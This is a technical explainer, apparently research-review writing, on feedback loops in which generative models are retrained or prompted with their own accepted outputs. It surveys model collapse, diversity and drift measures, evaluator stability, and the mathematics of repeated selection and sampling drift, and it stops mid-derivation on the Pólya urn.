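# Feedback loops when a generator conditions on its own accepted outputs

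## The loop, its parts and what is measured

Some generative AI systems store outputs that a person, a test or another model has approved, and use them when producing new ones. Each approval then influences later candidates for approval, which creates a feedback loop. The loop can improve the outputs, but it can also make them more alike, repeat earlier mistakes, or shift the standard for approval.

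An assistant that writes product descriptions for an online shop has all the parts of the loop. A language model, the generator, drafts a description. An editor, the evaluator, approves or rejects it, and this decision is the acceptance step. An automatic test or a second model could also be the evaluator. The software stores the approved descriptions in an archive. Before each new task, it looks up the five approved descriptions most similar to the new product and puts them into the model's prompt. Letting them influence new drafts in this way is called conditioning. If the shop mixes in descriptions that its copywriters wrote before the assistant arrived, those are reference data, which means material from outside the loop.

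### Three routes back into the generator

The shop could use its archive in three ways. It could train the model on the approved descriptions, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It could paste approved descriptions into the prompt word for word, as above, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or it could have a model distil the archive into notes, such as "name the material in the first sentence", and put those in the prompt. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps), similarly distinguishes raw storage, with one entry per past run, from rules that a model infers from many runs.

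Training on the archive has no effect until someone runs the next training job, though the effect then reaches every prompt. Retrieval from the archive affects the very next task. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave a model web references for 101 "which are the best" questions, then replaced one reference per question with an article expanded from the model's own earlier answer. Ten fresh answers all named the same set of items for about 3% of the questions before the replacement and 22.8% after it.

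The routes also differ in how easily an operator can undo a mistake. Deleting a bad description from the archive keeps it out of the next prompt, but the descriptions that the model wrote under its influence stay. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this problem in agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A faulty rule guides a run, the record of the run enters memory, and a model later distils a new rule from that record with the same fault, even if someone has deleted the original rule. They call this error reproduction, though their evidence shows only that earlier and later rules are associated, not that one causes the other. With training, deleting the description doesn't change the weights, so the operator has to go back to an earlier version of the model and train again.

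Retrieval also gives the generator far fewer examples than retraining does. If one approved description in ten says how to repair the product, five drawn at random will all omit this 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), while a training set of a thousand will almost always include it. Five descriptions chosen for their similarity are probably even less varied. For this reason, Druck and Smith expect variety to fall more sharply under retrieval than under retraining.

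A distilled rule can rest on a single run and still steer hundreds of tasks. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) documents a faulty rule in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. According to the rule, a task involving a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run from which a model had distilled the rule contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task that it solves without memory. Verbatim records can also cause failures. In a case from *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a coding agent copied commands from a stored record into a project where they caused errors, while a distilled insight helped it finish the task. Neither form is clearly safer in general.

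### Model collapse, and what selection changes

Early research on these loops studied training, mostly without an acceptance step. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They used every output, good or bad, which is what they mean by "indiscriminate". Later models did worse on the original test text, but only slightly worse when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

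They named the effect model collapse. Early on, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. The main cause is sampling. In a sample of *M* outputs, anything with a probability below 1/*M* appears less than once on average, and the next model cannot learn what the sample left out.

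Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied the same thing in image generators. They define Model Autophagy Disorder, named by analogy with mad cow disease, as an increase from one generation to the next in the expected distance between a model's outputs and real data. They compared loops with no real data, with a fixed set of real data, and with fresh real data in every generation. Only enough fresh data in every generation kept quality and diversity from declining. To imitate cherry-picking, they also varied how strongly each generation favoured typical, good-looking images. With this bias, quality could hold up, but diversity fell faster. Whether new outputs replace the old data or accumulate beside them also matters.

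That variant comes closest to the shop's editor, and an acceptance step does change how the loop develops. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. One branch kept only the best 10% of images for each digit, as rated by a verifier, a second model that rates how real an image looks, while the other branch kept every image.

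The unfiltered branch degraded badly, while the filtered branch improved fast and then levelled off at a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 21.17. FID is a standard distance between generated and real images, and lower is better. A generator trained directly on 60,000 real images reached 17.56. But the verifier behind the strong results had also trained on 60,000 real images, so filtering added information that the generator had never had. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator plateaued early or even got worse.

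An acceptance step therefore passes both the evaluator's knowledge and its errors into the loop. In the linear regression model that Yi and colleagues analyse, repeated filtering pulls the estimate toward the verifier's belief about the answer, whether or not that belief is true. Similarly, repeated selection by a fixed preference criterion concentrates the outputs on whatever scores highest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that when an image generator was retrained on images chosen by simulated preference, aeroplanes, the most preferred of ten classes, took up a growing share of the output.

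Authors do not agree on what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Under one, any rise in test error counts as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without bound. Others concern the loss of rare cases or the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain.

Whether a loop has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the FID doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. They counted this as collapse, but a second group defined collapse as unbounded growth and took the same result as evidence that the loop had avoided it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes the lack of consensus and adds its own definition. Druck and Smith study a loop that involves no training and say it has collapsed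 when all ten answers in a round name the same items.

### Diversity, drift and the stability of evaluation

Diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another. The simplest measures count the distinct words in ten answers to one question, or the distinct products, people or places the answers mention. Distinct-*n* divides the number of different *n*-word sequences by their total number, including repeats. It is biased by length, so *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also reports a version that corrects for length and vocabulary. Other measures compare pairs of outputs, for instance by the overlap of their wording (self-BLEU) or by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Druck and Smith also had a model judge what share of pairs were paraphrases of each other.

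The usual measure for problems with checkable answers is coverage, or pass@k. It is the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. With *k* above 1, it can fall while pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, rises. For example, a generator that solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.3 per independent attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of about 97%. If it later solves 50 of the problems every time and the other 50 never, its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@10 falls to 50%.

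These measures can give different results for the same texts. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) uses two kinds of entropy to compare text from the start of a self-training loop with text from its ninth generation. The entropy that depends only on how many different items occur fell by 0.81 bits, while the one that gives more weight to how evenly the text is spread across its common items rose by 0.94 bits. Each change went in the same direction in all five repetitions, but distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU hardly moved, so those three measures alone would have revealed almost none of the change.

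Different measures of diversity can also start to fall at different times. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a small language model from scratch on logical expressions that all evaluate to True, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's output. The number of unique expressions held steady until about the tenth generation, but by then the average edit distance between pairs of expressions had already been falling steeply.

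Drift is cumulative change over the rounds. Researchers can measure it by running the same prompts in every round and comparing the answers with those from the first round or with real data. Shumailov and colleagues used their first model to score text from later models. More and more of that text was what the first model was likely to produce, but there was also a growing tail of text it would almost never have produced.

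Drift and loss of diversity often occur together, but they are different. When Druck and Smith asked for the best video games of all time, every first-round answer included *Half-Life* and no tenth-round answer did. A count of distinct titles would fall by one, but it would not show that the loop had dropped a title that every original answer included.

Stability of evaluation means that the same item still gets the same score. A test of stability can't detect changes smaller than the evaluator's ordinary noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language-model judges scored the same items three times, and on a benchmark of chatbot answers the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items. Averages are steadier. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a model scored 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean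 scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which is still about the size of the gap between neighbouring systems in the benchmark's ranking. An acceptance step usually acts on single verdicts, so the variation in single verdicts is more relevant than the variation in averages.

To detect a change in the standard beyond this noise, researchers use a frozen evaluator, meaning that the same model version or rater applies the same instructions to the same test items in every round. The shop could do roughly the same by putting old descriptions back into the editor's queue unmarked and checking whether the new decisions match the old ones. A stable evaluator can still be inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, found judges whose scores were consistent but wrong, each in its own direction, so repeating the scoring only made a biased estimate more precise.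 A judge that favours its own text over comparable text by others (self-preference) may do so with perfect consistency.

### Why a rising acceptance rate is ambiguous

The number that an operator most easily sees is the share of outputs that pass. In round *t* it equals

$$a_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\,A_t(x),$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces output $x$ and $A_t(x)$ is the probability that the evaluator accepts it. Either factor can push the rate up.

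Suppose the shop's assistant writes equal numbers of plain and unusual descriptions, and the editor accepts 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the unusual ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 60%. Some months later the rate is 80%. The descriptions may have improved, so that 95% of the plain ones and 65% of the unusual ones now deserve to pass. The editor may instead have become more lenient and now accept those same percentages even though the descriptions haven't changed. Or the assistant may now write five plain descriptions for every unusual one, which also raises the rate to 80% if neither kind has improved and the editor accepts the same share of each as before.

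Splitting the figures by type reveals the narrowing, but it can't distinguish better descriptions from more lenient evaluation, because both produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, the shop needs to use a frozen evaluator or send old descriptions through the queue again.

The experiment by Briesch and colleagues shows how misleading a pass rate can be. It had no acceptance step, but a program could check whether each expression was true. The share of True expressions first dropped by around 20%, then rose to 100% by the sixth generation. By generation 39 the model was producing the same expression over and over. Throughout the second half of the run, every output would have passed a test for truth. The loop had amplified the majority in its starting data without making the model better at logic. When the researchers started from expressions that were all False, the share of False ones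 rose to 100% in the same way.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematical models of these loops to prove that a mechanism exists and to determine where it leads in the limit, under stated assumptions such as a fixed sample size or an evaluator that never changes. These proofs do not show whether a real system meets the assumptions or runs for enough rounds to get near the limit. Shumailov and colleagues point out that their theorems concern infinitely many generations and their experiments only a few.

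Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes because they can vary one part of the loop and hold the rest constant. Their weakness is that their conditions are far from those in practice. In Druck and Smith's experiment, the only new articles were the model's own. Briesch and colleagues used a model with about 10 million parameters and could run most of their configurations only once.

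Reports from deployed systems cover real users and real volumes, but they seldom include a comparison group, and the operator decides what to disclose. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), a paper from the company Latrix about AI characters with continuing simulated lives, reports that the company's production setting cut the repetition of themes from 61.8% to 39.4% over 40 simulated days. Latrix published its measure of repetition but keeps its method for reducing it a trade secret, so outsiders can look for the same problem in other systems but cannot reproduce the remedy.

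## Theory of repeated selection by a fixed criterion

The loop is easiest to analyse when the evaluator's preferences never change and each new generator learns only from the outputs the evaluator chose in the previous round. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-term result of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating case was Midjourney, an image service that offers four images per prompt and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices, even though the dataset omits the rejected images and the users' reasons.

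### From one choice to a new generator

Suppose the shop's assistant writes $K$ drafts of each description and the editor picks one. Let the reward $r(x)$ be a number for how much the editor likes draft $x$. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the editor picks draft $x_k$ with probability

$$P(x_k\ \text{chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, extended to $K$ options. A better draft is more likely to win but can still lose, and the probabilities depend only on differences in reward. If two drafts' rewards differ by 0.5, the better one wins 62% of the time.

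The next generator is then fitted to the chosen drafts, and the theory assumes a perfect fit. Its probability of writing $x$ equals the probability that $x$ was the chosen draft in the round before. Since $x$ could have been any one of the $K$ drafts, this gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(x_j)}}\right],$$

where the average runs over the $K-1$ competing drafts. The factor in the brackets is above 1 on average for outputs that tend to beat their competitors and below 1 for the others. It can't exceed $K$, so a small number of drafts limits how fast any output can spread.

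With many drafts the formula becomes simpler. The sum over the competitors approaches $K$ times the generator's average value of $e^{r}$, by the law of large numbers, and the single term $e^{r(x)}$ beside it becomes negligible. The two $K$s cancel:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ rounds, $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, so small differences in reward compound. If one output's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 1.65 in one round and 148 in ten.

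Ferbach and colleagues point out that the same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Developers using this method explicitly maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution weights each output by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Running the selection loop for $t$ rounds gives the same result as setting $\beta = 1/t$. The loop therefore optimises the editor's preferences even if nobody has written them down or meant to optimise them, and each further round is equivalent to a smaller penalty for moving away from the original generator.

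### Small advantages over ten rounds

As an illustration, let the assistant start with 50% plain descriptions, 30% chatty ones and 20% vivid ones, and let their rewards be 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The editor's taste is mild. In a direct comparison a vivid description beats a plain one 62% of the time and a chatty one 57% of the time. The shares develop as follows (rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more or less than 1):

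| | Plain | Chatty | Vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 1 round, many drafts | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| After 5 rounds, many drafts | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| After 10 rounds, many drafts | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| After 10 rounds, two drafts | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Ten rounds of choosing between two drafts have about the same effect, in the same direction, as five rounds of choosing among many drafts.

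The share of chatty descriptions rises slightly at first and then falls. A style's share grows only while its $e^{r}$ is above the current average, and that average keeps rising as the vivid descriptions spread. An early gain therefore doesn't mean a style will last.

The speed of selection depends on how much the rewards still differ. With many drafts, the mean of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by the variance of $e^{r}$ divided by that mean. Repeated selection removes these differences, and the outputs' shares stop changing only when every remaining output has the same reward.

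Outputs with equal rewards keep their proportions because the multiplier depends only on the reward. If three quarters of the vivid descriptions are about the material and one quarter about the maker, and the editor likes both equally, the ratio is still three to one after ten rounds, at 0.69 and 0.23 of all descriptions. Ferbach and colleagues prove the general result that, in the limit, the generator's distribution is its starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward and rescaled.

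In this model, outputs lose diversity only because their rewards differ. A coarse criterion, such as "under 80 words", preserves all the variety among the outputs that meet it, while a criterion that ranks every output above or below every other preserves almost none. For this reason, Ferbach and colleagues capped the reward in one toy experiment, making it flat within a certain distance of a target point. The theory then predicts that the outputs will fill the flat region rather than shrink to the target point.

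### What the derivation assumes

The theory assumes that the new generator reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs exactly, which requires unlimited samples. A real network trained on a few thousand choices blurs some distinctions and misses rare outputs, and in a finite archive some outputs can disappear by chance even when all are equally good. The theory also assumes that the editor's taste stays the same no matter how many vivid descriptions the editor reads, which may not be true of people or models.

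In this model, the loop also can't produce new kinds of output. Each round multiplies existing probabilities, so an output that starts at zero probability stays there, and the highest reward in the limit is one the starting generator could already reach. Real generators do produce new things after training, some better and some worse than before, so the model may understate both how much a loop can improve and how badly it can go wrong. It also describes only training, not how a language model reacts to five approved descriptions in its prompt.

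Finally, each generator so far has learned only from the latest choices. Many archives also keep the old ones, which slows the loop considerably. Suppose the shop starts with an archive in the original proportions, adds an equally large batch of choices in every round, and trains each new generator on the whole archive. With the same rewards and many drafts, the archive after ten rounds contains 33% plain, 29% chatty and 38% vivid descriptions, compared with 92% vivid in the loop without old choices. Vivid descriptions still dominate eventually, but this takes far longer because each new batch is a smaller part of the archive than the one before.

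### An acceptance step that makes mistakes

Many acceptance steps pass or reject one output at a time. If $A(x)$ is the probability that the evaluator accepts $x$, and the next generator learns from everything accepted, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{A(x)}{a_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the acceptance rate. This is the rule for many drafts again, with the acceptance probability in place of $e^{r}$. What counts is how often an output passes compared with the others, whether or not it deserves to.

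As a second example, suppose 60% of the outputs are correct, 30% contain errors that the evaluator can usually detect, and 10% contain errors that it can't. The evaluator accepts 90% of the correct outputs, 10% of those with detectable errors and 90% of those with undetectable errors. The acceptance rate is 66% in the first round, 86% in the second and almost 90% in the third, where it stays. Correct outputs rise from 60% to about 86% of the total, but outputs with undetectable errors also rise, from 10% to about 14%, because both groups make up a larger share once those with detectable errors are filtered out.

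The operator would see the system improve rapidly, and most of the improvement would be real. The rest would be errors that the criterion does not detect. These errors pass as often as correct outputs do, so further rounds cannot remove them, and the ratio of correct outputs to undetected errors stays at six to one.

Even a small difference between the acceptance rates of correct outputs and unseen errors would upset this balance over many rounds. If the evaluator accepted unseen errors 95% of the time, perhaps because wrong answers sound more confident, they would become as common as correct outputs after about 33 rounds, and the overall acceptance rate would keep rising. If it accepted them 85% of the time, the ratio of unseen errors to correct outputs would halve about every 12 rounds. Repeated selection can thus turn an evaluator's slight preference for either correct outputs or errors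 into a large effect on which outputs remain. In Yi and colleagues' regression model, the pull toward the verifier's belief follows the same logic.

### What reference data change

Now let a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of every training set be reference data with distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and let the rest be the evaluator's choices. Ferbach and colleagues show that, if the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value, so the evaluator's preferences still have an effect. They also show that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution when $\alpha$ is large enough. They did not prove that the loop converges.

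Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, supplied a proof for two cases. With many candidates, the loop converges to

$$p_*(x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{r(x)}/c},$$

where $c$ is the average of $e^{r}$ at the end point itself. For the shop, with its original mix of descriptions as reference data, the formula gives these long-run shares:

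| Reference data | Plain | Chatty | Vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A small amount of reference data thus prevents any style from disappearing, but the mix still shifts far from the original. Even with 50% reference data, the vivid descriptions end up with almost one and a half times their starting share.

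For a finite number of candidates $K$, the proof needs much more reference data. Its share $\alpha$ must exceed $(K-1)/K$, which is one half for two candidates and three quarters for four. Above this threshold, each round multiplies the gap between runs from any two starting points by at most $K(1-\alpha)$, which is less than 1, so the loop reaches the same end point from anywhere. Below it, Zhao and colleagues leave convergence open. They find it odd that the requirement gets stricter as $K$ grows but is much weaker when $K$ is infinite. The threshold may reflect the method of proof more than the behavior of the loop, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a recommended amount of reference data.

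Reference data also make the result less sensitive to small changes in the evaluator's preferences. Without them, if a witty style has a reward of 0.49 and the vivid one 0.50, the output becomes entirely vivid in the limit, but raising the witty style's reward by 0.02 makes it entirely witty instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect when some outputs are almost as good as the best. However, with a lead of 0.01, the ratio between the two styles takes 69 rounds to double, so a loop that runs for five or ten rounds won't come near the limit.

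With enough reference data, the bound holds in every round. For four candidates and 90% reference data, changing each reward by up to 0.1 shifts the probability of any group of outputs by at most about 1.7 percentage points.

The source of the reference data matters as much as the quantity. In the example with unseen errors, suppose that one fifth of every training set is known to be correct. Once the visible errors are gone, the unseen ones shrink by a fifth each round, although the evaluator still can't detect them. If the operator instead uses the generator's own first-round outputs as reference data, the ratio stays at six to one because those outputs contain the same unseen errors.

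### Evaluators who disagree

A real acceptance step rarely reflects one consistent taste. Zhao and colleagues model disagreement by adding random noise to each candidate's reward, drawn separately for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one. When the noise has the same distribution for all outputs, the loop without reference data still converges to the outputs with the highest reward.

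Noise that is larger for some outputs than for others can change which output wins in the limit. With many candidates, the winner depends on the average of $e^{r}$ over the evaluators, which gives high rewards more weight than low ones. Suppose every evaluator gives one description a reward of 0.5, while half give another 1.5 and the other half give it −0.7. The second description wins in the limit because its average of $e^{r}$ is higher, 2.5 against 1.6, even though its average reward is lower, 0.4 against 0.5.

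Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, object that such noise still leaves one shared preference underneath. They study evaluators who want different things. In each selection, a reward $r_1$ decides with probability $q$ and a conflicting reward $r_2$ decides otherwise. With many candidates the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right).$$

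The two separate denominators prevent the collapse. Evaluators of the first type always fill a fraction $q$ of the next training set, however rare their favourites are. When those favourites are rare, the first denominator is small, so each gets a large boost. Falahati and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the generator ends up dividing its outputs between the two groups of favourites, and that the division approaches $q$ to $1-q$ as the two tastes diverge. They also show that, among mixtures of the two groups, this division is the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise.

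How far apart the tastes must be for the minority's favourites to survive depends on the size of the minority. Suppose there are two kinds of output, each type of evaluator prefers its own kind by the same margin, and the minority makes 30% of the choices. Solving the update for its fixed point gives the minority's favourites a long-run share of about 24% if the margin is 2, but only 7% if the margin is 1. Below a margin of about 0.85 they disappear, because the minority's preference is too weak to offset the majority's larger share of the choices.

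A compromise can also remove the variety. Suppose the two groups are equally large, each rates its own favourites at 2 and the other group's at 0, and both would rate some third kind of output at 1.5. If the generator produces that third kind at all, it gradually replaces both groups' favourites completely. Many people would welcome this, but it is still a collapse to one kind of output. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all outputs outside the two groups of favourites become less common in every round. When Falahati and colleagues moved two targets closer together in a simulation, the outputs collapsed toward a compromise once the distance fell below about 2.

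Whether a minority taste survives also depends on the number of candidates per choice. With two candidates, a rare kind of output with share $s$ appears in about $2s$ of the comparisons. If only the 30% minority chooses it, its next share is about $0.6s$, so it dies out however strongly the minority prefers it. With four candidates the factor is 1.2, and the kind survives at a share of about 12% rather than 30%. Letting different people choose in turn therefore protects a minority taste only if each person sees enough candidates.

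Falahati and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using preferences that each favoured one class. They used entropy to measure how evenly the generated images were spread across the classes. Entropy is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if every class is equally common. The final entropy was 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two balanced preferences and 1.69 with five. The FID, which measures distance from real images, was 100.0 with one preference and 35.9 with five.

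The result was much less favourable with unequal preferences. When one of two preferences determined 30% of the choices, the entropy was 0.036, practically the same as with one preference. For clearly separate tastes, the theory predicts a 30 to 70 split between two classes, which would have an entropy of 0.61. At 40%, the measured entropy was 0.79. The experiment supports the claim that balanced conflicting preferences preserve variety, but not the claim that every group keeps a share in proportion to its influence.

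### Malicious choices

In this model, an attacker who takes part in the acceptance step is one more evaluator with a conflicting preference. The attacker can do more damage when the honest evaluators only slightly prefer the best output. Suppose there are many candidates, and the attacker makes 5% of the choices and favours the second-best output by a margin of 1. In the long run, the second-best output takes over completely if the honest evaluators prefer the best by only 0.01, but dies out if they prefer it by 0.1. Such attacks should therefore work best when honest evaluators can barely tell the outputs apart or, in the extreme case, can't see the error at all.

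*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* compared honest curation in an image loop on CIFAR-10 with random attacks and with attacks that used gradients to search for the most damaging choices. Adding real images to each training set moved the generated images back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount of real data failed to defend the loop. This agrees with the fixed-point formula, in which reference data weaken every round's selection, including the malicious part, but don't correct the choices themselves.

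### Several generators that learn from one another

Most generated text and images on the web end up in the training data of more than one model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two generators that each learn from a mixture of real data, raw synthetic data and human-curated synthetic data. The synthetic data can come from either generator. For example, one generator might caption images while the other produces images from captions. They prove that the pair converges to a unique stable point if both training sets contain enough real data. The proof assumes well-behaved loss functions, which large neural networks generally don't have.

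Under the theory, stronger selection by a fixed criterion raises a single generator's average reward. This may not hold with two generators. Selection changes the first generator, the second learns from the changed outputs, and the second's outputs then feed back to the first. Zhang and colleagues calculate the total effect at the stable point and find that the indirect effect through the second generator can oppose the direct effect and outweigh it.

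Their worked example shows the reversal, but with its numbers, repeated retraining would move the pair of generators away from the stable point, because part of the influence is multiplied by about −1.64 each time it passes through both. The reversal doesn't depend on this flaw. Suppose a unit of curation makes captions 1 point livelier and, as a side effect, 1 point less specific. Half of any loss in specificity comes back through the image generator in the next cycle, so the total loss settles at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. If each lost point also makes the captions 0.8 points less lively through its effect on the images, the final change in liveliness is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. This loop does converge, and the captions end up duller than they would have been without the extra curation.

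Curating one generator's data can also harm the other generator. In a simulation with two simple statistical models, Zhang and colleagues increased the share of curated data for one of them. When the models influenced each other weakly, both scored better by their own criteria. When the influence was strong, the curated model still improved but the other got worse, and whoever runs the curated model would see only the improvement.

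Real data limit these effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as long as the share of real data stays above the level needed for convergence, each generator's long-run reward differs from what it would be with real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data. This bound limits both the gains and the harm from curation.

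## Theory of chance and early advantage in finite archives

The theory of repeated selection assumes unlimited samples. In a finite archive, the shares of different outputs also change by chance. Over enough rounds, chance can remove all the variety even if every output is equally likely to be accepted.

### Variety lost through copying

Suppose the shop's archive holds $N$ descriptions, and the software replaces all of them in each round. Each new description imitates one old description picked at random, and the editor approves everything. Let $H$ be the probability that two random draws from the archive, made with replacement, differ in style.

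After a replacement, both draws land on the same item with probability $1/N$, and then they can't differ. Otherwise they land on two separate items. Each of these copies an independently picked old item, so they differ exactly as often as two draws from the old archive did. On average, therefore,

$$H_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)H_t, \qquad H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t.$$

With ten items, about 35% of the initial value of $H$ remains after ten rounds (0.9 to the tenth power). With a thousand items, 99% remains after ten rounds, and it takes 693 rounds for $H$ to halve.

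This is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how the shares of gene variants change in a population of fixed size when no variant has an advantage. Geneticists call this change genetic drift. For an archive, "sampling drift" is a clearer name because the change comes from the finite sample in each round.

Eventually, every item in the archive descends from a single original. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, explains that each starting copy has the same chance of being that original. A style that begins with three of the ten descriptions therefore has a 30% chance of taking over and a 70% chance of disappearing. Across many shops, its average share stays at 30%, so an operator who looks only at the average would see no change even as every archive became uniform.

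Rare kinds usually disappear first. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, approximate the probability that a rare kind with starting share $p$ has disappeared by round $t$ as

$$P(\text{gone by round } t) \approx e^{-2Np/t}.$$

A kind with 100 of 10,000 items has about a 14% chance of disappearing by round 100 and a 37% chance by round 200. If the archive were ten times as large with the same shares, these probabilities would take ten times as many rounds to reach.

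### Where the genetic model is exact

The Wright–Fisher model provably describes some very simple generators. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that it applies exactly to a generator that learns only word frequencies and whose output replaces its entire training text each round. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, obtains the same result for any learner that reproduces the frequencies in its training sample.

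Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, two small sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. Benati and colleagues found a much closer match with a small network that learned to predict sequences of 30 states and then retrained on its own predictions. Over 100 repetitions, the first state disappeared after 311 rounds on average, and the distribution of these times closely followed their formula.

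In longer texts, phrases can disappear before individual words do. Riis trained a model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the previous two, then retrained it on its own output for ten rounds. Rare word combinations disappeared, so the model relied on shorter contexts and its text became more generic. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

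The genetic model is only an analogy for an archive that feeds a prompt. The shop's assistant reads five descriptions, combines them and sometimes invents something, while the Wright–Fisher model has one parent per item and no mutation. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) makes a similar analogy for language models, with words in place of gene variants. The analogy makes it plausible that a small archive loses variety by chance, but it doesn't predict a loss of 10% per round.

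### How much reference data sampling drift requires

Reference data act like immigrants who bring lost variants back into a population. Suppose each round combines $n$ copies from the archive with $m$ fresh items from an unchanging outside source. Gilestro shows that variety then settles at a fixed fraction of the source's variety. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, this fraction is approximately

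$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}.$$

The formula no longer depends on the number of copies, so one fresh item per round preserves about two thirds of the source's variety, and ten preserve 95%, whether the archive holds two hundred items or two million.

When selection follows a fixed preference, the effect of reference data depends on its share of the training set rather than the number of examples, as in the fixed-point formula of Zhao and colleagues. Ten reference descriptions in a training set of a million would protect most of the variety against sampling drift. But they would do almost nothing to counter an editor who prefers vivid descriptions, because they make up only 0.001% of the data.

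The 95% also concerns overall variety, which depends mostly on common items. If one reference description in a thousand explains how to repair the product, a batch of a thousand has only a 63% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the shop needs about three thousand descriptions in every round. Even then, the repair information can disappear in the next round of copying.

Gilestro's trained networks needed more reference data than the exact formula suggests. Without reference data, an image generator trained on handwritten digits went from thirty distinct types of output to one within fifteen rounds. It kept all thirty with about 10% real data, while a simulated exact copier needed about 5% to preserve 95% of its variety.

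### An archive that only grows

If the shop keeps every description, the standard model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

After $n$ draws, any particular sequence with $k$ red draws has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever the order. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the probability of $k$ red draws in total is

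$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

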